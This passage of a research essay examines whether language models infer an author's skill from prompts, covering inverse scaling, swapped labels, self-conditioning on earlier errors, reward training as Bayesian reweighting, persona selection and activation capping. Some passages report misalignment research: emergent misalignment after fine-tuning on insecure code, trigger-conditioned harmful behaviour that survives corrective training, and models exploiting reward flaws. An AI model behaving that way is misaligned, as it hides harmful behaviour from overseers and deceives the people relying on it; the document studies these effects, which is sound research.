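Li and colleagues compared the two processes by putting eight harmful answers in the prompts of models that had no harmful training. These models also gave harmful answers, but their harmfulness did not decrease with distance from the insecure code. The correlation between harmfulness and distance averaged +0.43, compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned models. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the prompted models had never seen the insecure code, so distance from the eight examples would have been a fairer measure for them. Costa and Vicente cite an experiment in which narrow examples in the prompt were enough to produce emergent misalignment. That experiment is closer to author inference from a prompt, but it also concerns malice rather than skill.

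### A writer's skill or the quality of a text

Even clear evidence that a model infers a general level of skill might not show that it represents an author. Suppose that all writers of quality $q$ would continue a given prompt in the same way. Grouping the author types by quality then gives

$$\sum_a p(\text{next}\mid a,\text{prompt})\,p(a\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_q p(\text{next}\mid q,\text{prompt})\,p(q\mid\text{prompt}),$$

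where $p(q\mid\text{prompt})$ is the total probability of all authors of quality $q$. A model that tracks "text of this quality" therefore makes exactly the same predictions as one that tracks authors. The encyclopedia that Andreas built has the same ambiguity. Each article had one author, so a network could have tracked the type of article without representing a person.

Author inference and continuation of surface patterns can lead to different predictions when a document has several writers. Suppose a file contains two buggy functions by one contributor and two clean functions by another, and that one contributor's skill is no evidence about the other's. The model must write the next function under one contributor's name. The bug rates from the worked example give the following predictions.

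| Contributor named for the next function | Model tracks each writer | Model tracks the whole file |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the two buggy functions | 28.5% | 27.3% |
| Wrote the two clean functions | 9.7% | 27.3% |

The experimenter should use a base model, since a chat-trained one might write as the assistant under either name. Swapping the names and the order of the functions would control for the effects of the names and of the most recent code. The next task should be unrelated to the earlier ones, and its score should exclude errors that appear in the prompt. Otherwise, an induction head could find the contributor's name and copy the flaw that came after it. In another condition, the prompt could include a note that the contributor wrote the buggy functions as a debugging exercise. Those bugs should then have little effect on the model's code if it tracks the writer's skill, but should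 still affect it if it tracks the quality of the text.

A model that passed these tests would meet the definition of author inference, because its estimate would be specific to one writer and would carry over to new tasks and new kinds of error. A skeptic could still say that the model tracks "text under this name", but the definition doesn't require a detailed picture of a person.

Some existing experiments include parts of this design. The arithmetic experiment gave each source its own record and tested it on a new operator, but the records were in the training data, not in a prompt. Nadaf kept the answers identical and changed only the description of the speaker. About 82 percent of the resulting set of directions lay outside those for writing style, so the model's representation of the speaker was partly separate from style. But the description stated the speaker's character, so the model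 did not have to infer it. Nam and colleagues compared wrong answers from the user and the assistant, but their models were chat-trained, and the answers were to the same question, so the models could have copied them.

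## Whether larger models imitate poor prompts more closely

Larger models generally predict text better, so they might also be better at predicting how a careless programmer's file continues. In the Codex experiment, the gap in quality between code written after correct examples and code written after buggy ones grew with model size, though such a gap can widen without the larger models imitating the buggy examples more closely.

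### Three measures that can disagree

Suppose a small model and a large model attempt the same tasks after good and bad prompts.

| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after a good prompt | 20% | 60% |
| Accuracy after a bad prompt | 15% | 45% |
| Gap | 5 points | 15 points |
| Share of accuracy kept | 75% | 75% |

After a bad prompt, the large model is still more accurate than the small one (45 percent against 15), which matters most to someone who has to work with a messy file. It also gains more from a better prompt, 15 percentage points against 5. Yet both models keep three quarters of their accuracy when the prompt is bad. Their error rates grow by different proportions, with the small model's rising 6 percent (from 80 errors per hundred answers to 85) and the large model's rising 38 percent (from 40 to 55).

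These measures also conflict in real data. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked the claims in long factual answers by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. After a supported claim, the next one was unsupported 74 percent of the time in the smallest model and 29 percent in the largest. After an unsupported claim, those rates were 1.08 and 1.71 times as high. These figures imply that accuracy after an unsupported claim rises with model size, from about 20 to 50 percent. But the gap between accuracy after a supported claim and after an unsupported one widens from about 6 to 21 points, and the share of accuracy kept after an unsupported claim falls from about 77 to 71 percent.

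Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable. But on one test, the share of supported claims rose from 37.1 percent in the smallest Qwen3 model to 75.2 percent in one with 32 billion parameters. Errors may also occur together because some parts of a topic are harder than others. That would be more noticeable in a large model, which gets the easy parts right.

### Why size could matter in either direction

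A larger model has more skill to withhold. Let $s$ be the probability that a model can solve a task under the best prompt, and $q$ the probability that the author it infers would solve it. If the two are independent, then

$$\text{accuracy}=s\,q,\qquad \text{gap}=s\,(q_{\text{good}}-q_{\text{bad}}),\qquad \text{share kept}=\frac{q_{\text{bad}}}{q_{\text{good}}}.$$

With the bug rates from the earlier worked example, $q$ is 0.89 after one clean function and 0.77 after one buggy function. Accuracy then falls from 17.8 to 15.4 percent for a model with $s=0.2$, and from 53.4 to 46.2 percent for one with $s=0.6$. The drop is three times as large for the second model (7.2 points rather than 2.4), although both models make the same inference from the bug and keep about 87 percent of their accuracy.

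A larger model may also infer the author better. A model that doesn't distinguish buggy code from clean code is equally accurate after either, but one that does keeps a smaller share of its accuracy after buggy code. A fall in that share as models grow is therefore better evidence of closer imitation than a widening gap between accuracy after clean code and accuracy after buggy code.

The main reason to doubt that larger models imitate poor prompts more closely is that a model that recognizes an error can also avoid or correct it. A model trained to give correct answers can work around a bug it recognizes, but one trained only to predict text can take the bug as evidence of a careless author.

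Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found that larger base models resist some kinds of misleading text better and others worse. They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters on simple, unfinished factual sentences, such as "The capital of Germany is". Before each sentence they placed either a false statement (for example, that the capital is Munich) or a random word, such as "Calculator". They then measured how much this raised the misleading word's logit, the score from which the model computes the word's probability.

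The false statement raised that score by 9.69 in the smallest model but only 2.30 in the largest. The random word raised it by 0.82 in the smallest and 1.97 in the largest. The Pythia models showed the same two trends. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at continuing patterns and at filtering out claims that conflict with what they have learned, but that a random word contains no claim to filter out. So even base models can become more resistant to a false statement as they get larger. But the experiment did not test whether one false statement makes a model more likely to get other facts wrong, as author inference would predict.

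Larger models do not always copy more. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models acting as agents, just after one of their tool calls had failed. Within a model family, the larger version was less likely to repeat the failed call. The paper attributes this to less copying, not to a better understanding of the error message.

### Imitating mistakes from the training text

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest for tasks on which models do worse as they get better at predicting text. Eleven of the 99 submissions won prizes. The paper proposes four causes for the worse performance, one of which is "unwanted imitation" of the faulty reasoning and misinformation in the training text. Larger models are better at predicting patterns, so they should also be better at predicting these errors.

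Only one winning task fell into this category. It gave models statements such as "If John has a pet, then John has a dog" and "John doesn't have a dog", and asked whether it follows that John has no pet. It does, but people often get this type of inference wrong. In most model families, the smaller models scored near 100 percent and the larger ones near zero. However, the correct answer was always "Yes", so a small model could get a perfect score by giving that answer every time. The drop could reflect a change in which answer the models favored.

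McKenzie and colleagues also count the Codex result as unwanted imitation. In their reading, larger Codex models wrote more correct code even after prompts with subtle bugs, but the gap between their performance on buggy and bug-free prompts grew. They reason that buggy code in the training text is probably followed by more buggy code. But the gap can widen just because larger models do better on bug-free prompts, even if bugs reduce performance by the same proportion. Without exact pass rates, it is hard to know whether that proportion also grew.

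The best-known early case of larger models doing worse comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of common misconceptions. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17 percent less truthful on it than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on trivia questions of the same form that did not involve misconceptions.

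The scoring favored small models, because an irrelevant or noncommittal answer counted as truthful. But larger models also did worse when they had to choose from a set of given answers. Lin and colleagues had removed many questions that the largest GPT-3 reliably got right, which made the test harder for that model in particular.

TruthfulQA's questions are not badly written, so it measures imitation of popular beliefs rather than quality matching. The trend also didn't last. In the experiment with user biographies, GPT-4 answered far more of the questions correctly than the smaller Llama 3 8B. Developers had trained both models to answer as assistants, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues report similar reversals on their tasks. GPT-4 answered the pet questions almost perfectly, and performance on 7 of the 11 winning tasks began to improve at the largest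 sizes of Google's PaLM model. On some of these, though, the largest PaLM was still worse than the smallest.

### Following wrong labels and false rules

Following a wrong example sometimes takes skill. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 demonstrations per label and swapped an increasing share of the labels. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the swapped labels should fall below 50 percent, the score for guessing, while one that relied on the words' ordinary meaning should stay above it.

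Small models' accuracy changed little even when every label was wrong. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent, a quarter of what it had been. Here it did worse than the small models by all three measures. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about the level of guessing, so Wei and colleagues grouped it with the small models.

Another test replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, which suggests that large models are better at learning a new rule from the prompt. This supports the idea that large models learn swapped labels as a code. Training matters as well as size. PaLM's accuracy fell to 31 percent when all the labels were swapped, but its instruction-tuned versions never did clearly worse than random guessing.

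The difference between small and large models is not sharp. GPT-J, with only 6 billion parameters, lost much of its accuracy in the earlier experiment with swapped labels, though that experiment used different tasks. However, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites work in which smaller models struggled to follow swapped labels even after hundreds of examples.

*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tests models with false scientific theories instead of wrong labels. Each of its 3,500 prompts contains a false theory, several examples that follow it, and then a question. The wording hints that the theory is, for example, someone's personal idea. Among answers that matched either the truth or the theory, the share that matched the truth fell from 27.58 percent in Qwen3's 0.6-billion-parameter base model to 24.12 percent in the 14-billion-parameter one. Over the same range,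 accuracy on a general test of learning from valid examples rose from 44.85 to 72.25 percent.

The decline of 3.5 points is small, but the larger model's greater knowledge evidently did not help it resist. Removing the examples raised the share of true answers by about 30 points on average, compared with 7.5 points for removing the statement of the theory. More capable models still followed many of the false theories. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the true answer 55 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash only 14 percent. Some of the false answers may not be ordinary mistakes, because a reader could reasonably read the question as being about what the theory predicts.

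Size also has no consistent effect on how often a chat-trained model repeats a wrong answer. Nam and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger version of each of three models on difficult science questions after the assistant had given the same wrong answer ten times. The larger Qwen2.5 model repeated that answer in 90 percent of its errors, compared with 75 percent for the smaller one. The larger Llama model repeated it less often than the smaller one (77 percent compared with 90), and both Gemma models repeated it almost every time.

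### Errors in a model's own history

These experiments changed examples or answers that the model did not need to build on. In long tasks, a model also has to continue from its own earlier work. Sinha, Arun and colleagues studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), using a task so simple that ignorance or poor planning was unlikely to cause mistakes. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the user gives one word, and the model must look up its number and add it to a running total. For example, if the total is 57 and the next word's value is −64, the model should answer −7.

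Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although later turns required no more knowledge than the first.

The error rate per turn rose as the task went on, though even a constant rate would eventually have produced a mistake in most runs. Sinha and colleagues scored each update separately, so a wrong total did not automatically make the next answer wrong. They considered whether the rise came from the growing length of the conversation, which might make the task harder, or from self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors because the conversation contains its earlier ones.

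To separate the effect of conversation length from that of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length does matter. This loss was smaller in larger models, and very large ones, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still nearly perfect at turn 100.

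Even in the very large models, accuracy fell further when the history contained errors, and it kept falling as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues conclude that greater size does not reduce self-conditioning, and in one place they state that greater size increases it. Any increase may be partly due to the choice of measure, because larger models are more accurate after a correct history and so their accuracy can drop by more.

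Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model continues its history in the most likely way, which they compare to drifting toward a personality that makes errors. If so, the model would be inferring what kind of author it is from its own earlier answers. But it could also be continuing a pattern of wrong totals in the conversation without estimating anyone's skill. It is less likely to be copying one particular wrong number, because the correct total changes from turn to turn.

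The Qwen3 models did not self-condition when they reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Writing out the steps was not enough to prevent self-conditioning, since Gemma3 models still did worse after a history of errors when they reasoned step by step.

The researchers propose two reasons for the difference. Developers trained the Qwen3 reasoning models with rewards for correct answers, which may have made them less likely to continue the text in the most probable way. The conversation history also left out their reasoning from earlier turns, so they could reason about each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers. Deleting older turns also helped models that did not reason, which fits the second explanation.

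Self-conditioning may also affect agents on more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed attempts at three sets of agent tasks and judged that 20 to 48 percent of the failures resembled self-conditioning. The estimate is rough because agents can also repeat a failed action when they don't know what else to try.

### Why failed drafts still harm models that reason

The Qwen3 results seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, who found that failed drafts made reasoning models less accurate and that greater size did little to help. The type of model can't explain the difference, because both studies tested Qwen3 models that reason before answering, and the drafts made those less accurate too.

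Differences between the tasks probably explain more. A model can work out a running total from the dictionary and the words so far, without relying on its earlier answers. In the main draft experiment, the model could hardly ignore the failed attempt, because the prompt told it to check that attempt step by step before solving the same problem. A draft also contains a whole line of argument, which can make one approach seem natural and others harder to find. A wrong total is just a number, and it leaves the method for calculating the next total unchanged.

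A wrong draft can still influence a model that recognizes it is wrong. In cases where a model had correctly rejected the draft, Cheng and colleagues found that the Nemotron models recovered most or all of their usual accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct artificial errors and similarly found that the models often repeated their own mistakes even after catching them.

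Reasoning therefore seems to protect a model best when the model can solve the task without using the earlier work. To test this, researchers could give the Qwen3 models failed drafts of unrelated problems. The models' accuracy should not change if they ignore work they don't need, but it should fall if they infer from the drafts that the writer is a weak mathematician, even though the drafts contain nothing useful to copy.

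## Whether chat training fixes one competent assistant

The Qwen3 reasoning models that stayed accurate after a history of wrong answers had gone through chat training, which included rewards for correct answers. A base model infers an author from the prompt, and such training could replace that author with a competent assistant that stays the same across prompts.

### Separate roles for user and assistant

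Chat markers separate the user's writing from the assistant's, and in instruction-tuning data, good answers can follow clumsy requests as well as polished ones. The request is then about equally probable whether or not the assistant is competent. By Bayes' rule, a request, even one containing a buggy file, therefore hardly changes the odds that the assistant is competent, though it is still evidence about the user. Those odds start out very high because nearly every assistant turn in the data is good.

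This works only if the data include bad requests with good answers. A model trained only on well-written requests would have no examples of how the assistant answers a garbled one, and it might fall back on what it learned in pretraining. Separate roles also don't stop the assistant's earlier mistakes from affecting its later answers, because those mistakes are evidence that this assistant makes mistakes. Nam and colleagues found that chat-trained models often repeat such mistakes.

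Training with rewards favors competence more directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer and supply the reward instead. Correct code should get a higher reward than buggy code, so the reward favors a competent author even after a bad prompt.

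### How far a reward outweighs the prompt

Developers usually penalize the model for moving far from its starting point, because it might otherwise exploit flaws in the reward. Let $p_{\text{base}}(x)$ be the starting model's probability of an output $x$, $r(x)$ the reward for that output, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Training then looks for the probabilities $p$ that maximize

$$J(p)=\mathbb{E}_{p}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}),$$

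where the first term is the average reward and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far $p$ has moved from $p_{\text{base}}$. The best solution is

$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out, rewrites the objective as $J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so no other choice of $p$ does as well as $p^*$.

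*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ takes the place of the likelihood, as if it were evidence that the output is good. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so $p_{\text{base}}$ already includes whatever the base model inferred from the prompt.

Suppose a competent author's outputs earn a reward 1 higher than other authors'. With $\beta=0.5$, training multiplies the odds of a competent author by $e^2$, or about 7.4. With a weaker penalty of $\beta=0.2$, it multiplies them by $e^5$, or about 148.

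| Prompt | Competent author's share in the base model | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 76% | 98% |
| Poor | 5% | 28% | 89% |

The reward outweighs the evidence in the prompt but doesn't erase it. For any value of $\beta$, the odds of a competent author are about eight times as high after the ordinary prompt as after the poor one. The gap between the prompts grows from 25 percentage points to 48 with $\beta=0.5$, then shrinks to 10 with $\beta=0.2$. A lightly trained chat model could therefore look more sensitive to poor prompts than its base model. In the earlier example, each buggy function multiplied the odds of a careless programmer by 6, so a reward factor of 7.4 would offset one buggy function but not two.

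These figures assume that training has reached the optimum even for poor prompts, which may be rare in the training data. They also assume that the reward measures what users need, although human raters may prefer an answer that merely agrees with them. Finally, they assume that every output by a competent author earns exactly 1 more than every output by anyone else. Real rewards depend on the output, so training also makes a careless programmer's correct functions more likely. If a correct function earns 1 and a buggy one earns 0, then with $\beta=0.5$ the bug rates from the worked example fall from 11 to 1.6 percent after a clean function and from 23 to 3.9 percent after a buggy one.

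The starting model has usually already had instruction tuning, so it favors good answers before any reward training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also cautions that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the effect better than its size in a real system.

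### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe chat training similarly. In their persona selection model, chat training refines the Assistant, one of the base model's many characters. For each training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request, and predict that training on the example will make the Assistant more like that character. In the strictest version, fine-tuning is a Bayesian update about who is writing, in which hypotheses that predicted the training answers gain weight. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong.

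Part of their evidence is that chat-trained models reuse what base models have learned. A sparse autoencoder built for a base model usually works on the chat-trained version too. In one comparison they cite, fewer than 1 percent of features were specific to the chat-trained model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detect emotion equally well in base and instruction-tuned models. This reuse fits the idea that training selects a character from an existing range, but it also suggests the less competent characters are still in the model, where a prompt might bring them out.

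Without chat markers, a chat-trained model can behave much like a base model. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", it continued them as if they were part of a data file from a programming notebook. It might also continue a careless programmer's file with more careless code if the file had no chat markers.

However, chat training can affect text outside the assistant's turn. In another test, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip would decide its task, with heads for a probability problem and tails for helping to poison a city's water. The model then completed the user's sentence about how the coin landed. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence that chat-trained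 models no longer purely predict text.

### Finding the assistant in a model's activations

For *The Assistant Axis*, researchers instructed three chat-trained models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five instructions per role. The researchers kept the answers that were sufficiently in character and averaged the activations for each role. They also averaged the activations for answers the models gave as themselves.

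The researchers then looked for the directions along which the roles' activations differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards, ghosts and tricksters to reviewers, analysts and consultants. The models' default activations were close to the consultants' end. They defined the assistant axis as the average default activation minus the average activation over the roles, which gave nearly the same direction.

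This axis does not mainly measure skill, though the two are related. "Fool" was among the roles least like the default assistant in two of the models, and "methodical" and "meticulous" were each among the traits most like it in one model. But in Gemma, a different direction separated "amateur" from "perfectionist", and the default assistant was at neither end. So a model could remain recognizably the assistant while the quality of its work varied.

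Steering along the axis changed how readily the models gave up their usual identity. When told that it was a debugger, Qwen still gave its name as Qwen, but steering it away from the assistant end made it claim to be Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

The axis seems to exist before chat training. The researchers gave Gemma's base model answers written by the chat-trained version, and the main directions in its activations were nearly identical to those in the chat-trained version. This shows that the base model can distinguish the roles, but not that it would write as an assistant by default. When the researchers steered base models towards the assistant end of the axis, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often mentioned a spiritual purpose.

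To prevent a model from leaving the assistant end, the researchers set a lower limit on its position along the axis, a method they call activation capping. At each chosen layer, they replaced the activations $h$ with

$$h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0),$$

where $v$ is the axis, scaled to length one, $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the model's position along it, and $\tau$ is the limit. If the position is above $\tau$, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of $v$ to bring it up to $\tau$. They set $\tau$ near the default assistant's average position.

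Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent when prompts asked Qwen and Llama to play characters likely to help with harmful requests. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional understanding. The researchers had used these same tests to choose the layers and the limit, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

They did not test capping on prompts that contain poor work. Capping should help if buggy code lowers quality by moving the model away from the assistant end, but it should make little difference if the model stays at that end and still predicts worse code.

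Later studies have reused the method, though not to check the effect of capping. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis from 40 prompts that either an assistant or another character could plausibly answer. It also controls for features that shift activations along the axis only because they happen to point in a similar direction. Costa and Vicente examined a larger Qwen3 model after it was trained on insecure code and found that the change in its assistant persona could be more complicated than a shift along one line.

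### Stability over long conversations

The study that introduced the axis also measured models' positions on it over conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. The models stayed in the assistant's usual range when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous answer. The researchers infer that the position depends mostly on the latest message, though that message depends on the conversation so far.

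Very long coding sessions may shift a model away from its usual assistant manner. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations, and some drifted substantially after a long coding transcript. Summarizing the transcript did not reliably reverse the drift, but a single reminder of the intended role largely did. The drift mostly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves, which need not make their code worse. The main comparison used a transcript from another model, so it doesn't show how far each model would drift over a session of its own.

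Other studies measure drift from a role that the prompt assigns. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which copies of LLaMA-2-70B talked to each other and drifted significantly from their assigned personas within eight rounds. One proposed cause is that a model attends less to its original instructions as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence that models gradually stop following a user's constraints and return to their default behavior. This return to the default supports the idea of a fixed assistant, because the default outlasts the assigned role.

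### Base and chat-trained versions of the same model

The most direct test would be to give a base model and its chat-trained version the same tasks after the same good and bad prompts. No published experiment seems to have used this test to measure skill.

The swapped-label experiment by Wei and colleagues comes closest to testing this. The base model PaLM followed the swapped labels, but its instruction-tuned versions did not. Instruction tuning had not made the models worse at learning from examples in general, since the smallest tuned version was 9.6 percent more accurate than its base model when the labels were meaningless. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary labels, none of them swapped, restored the ability to follow swapped labels. So instruction tuning probably changed the models' tendencies rather than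 what they could learn. The tuned models may have relied more on the ordinary meaning of the labels, which could happen without training having fixed one competent assistant.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with split words, only the base models wrote misspellings of their own, but this result concerns spelling more than skill. Zhou and colleagues pooled the results of their study of weak English across 34 models, so we can't tell from it what chat training changed.

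Chat training can improve a model on some ordinary tasks and make it worse on others. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of two code models. The tuned versions solved more problems than the base versions when completing code from the beginning, but fewer when filling a gap in existing code. In one gap-filling test, extra or redundant code accounted for 10 percent of the base Qwen2.5-Coder's failures and 48 percent of the tuned version's. A tuned model may therefore do worse in the middle of a file for reasons unrelated to the quality of the surrounding code.

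*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests how well OLMo-2-7B recalls information from earlier in the prompt after each stage of its training. Failures fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 after instruction tuning, then to 49 after preference tuning and 48 after reward training. If quality matching changed in the same way, most of the effect would come from learning to imitate good answers, not from rewards. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) also compares training stages, but it measures how a persona description changes a model's answers to questions about attitudes.

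OLMo-2 would suit the missing experiment because checkpoints from every stage of its training are public. Researchers could give each checkpoint the Codex prompts twice, once with the existing code as plain text and once with it inside the user's turn. If training has fixed one competent assistant, the pass rate should be the same whether the code in the user's turn is clean or buggy. If rewards only reweight the base model's outputs, both pass rates should rise, but buggy code should still raise the odds of a bug by about the same factor. If the competent assistant depends on chat markers, the gap between the pass rates should return when researchers remove the markers.

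### One character, several or none

Wrong examples, typos and descriptions of the user still affect current models' output. If training has selected one competent character, most of these effects should come from copying, confusion or lost information, and many appear to. But chat training can also make a model inconsistent. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble the training data from separate chunks, and that models learn accidental patterns in each chunk along with the intended behavior. For example, a model may reject a true statement when the question has a particular format.

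Marks and colleagues describe a similar case. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, then answered "No" and corrected itself. They suggest the model was combining conflicting beliefs about the Assistant. The case also shows that a chat-trained model's sensitivity to its prompt doesn't have to be inherited from the base model.

The view that chat training adds a thin layer over many characters explains this more easily. The blogger nostalgebraist argues that developers never fully specified the assistant, so models fill in the character from pretraining text and inconsistent examples. The blog post *RL creates split personas* proposes that reward training teaches a model to adopt whichever persona earns the most reward in a given context, and that training in other settings cancels the general change in character but leaves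 part of the change specific to that context. The post reports no new experiments, but *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a similar pattern in harmful behavior, which seemed to disappear after corrective training but returned when the prompt contained certain triggers.

Marks and colleagues consider a version of this view in which a simple mechanism determines which character the model portrays. If developers train a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could portray someone who is lying, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. Similarly, a poor prompt might switch a model to a less skilled character, even if its usual assistant character is consistently competent.

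Other critics doubt that models trained heavily with rewards portray any character. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* accepts that weak reward training may select among personas, but argues that strong training favors whatever earns reward, whether or not a person would write it. Its main evidence is that a model's reasoning can become less readable under such training. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* points out that a model can reason by generating an answer, writing "wait", generating another and picking the best. A character may influence which answers the model generates and which it picks, but the procedure doesn't require a character.

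The reweighting formula helps show when this objection applies. With a strong penalty, training mostly adjusts the probabilities of things the base model might already have written. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the model increasingly produces the highest-reward outputs, however unlikely any author would have been to write them. Marks and colleagues note that networks with no pretraining have learned to play chess at a superhuman level from rewards alone, so those networks can't have been imitating human players. The researchers expect that much more reward training would make models less like their base models, but they did not find the persona selection model less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

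There is some evidence that reasoning models write differently. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) sorts paragraphs of models' reasoning into eight personas that the researchers chose. An "explorer" persona appeared midway through the reasoning of three reasoning models but was almost absent from that of a chat model without reasoning training. Reasoning training may have taught the models a new way of working or brought out a way of writing already present in pretraining text.

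A model's picture of the author should affect the quality of its work least where training has strongly rewarded correct answers. That would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed about as many tests in messy repositories as in clean ones. It would also explain why poorly written requests for emails and stories still got less useful responses, since no program can check that kind of writing. It is harder to explain why failed drafts made reasoning models worse at contest mathematics, where correct answers are easy to reward, but the models may just have reused the drafts' structure.
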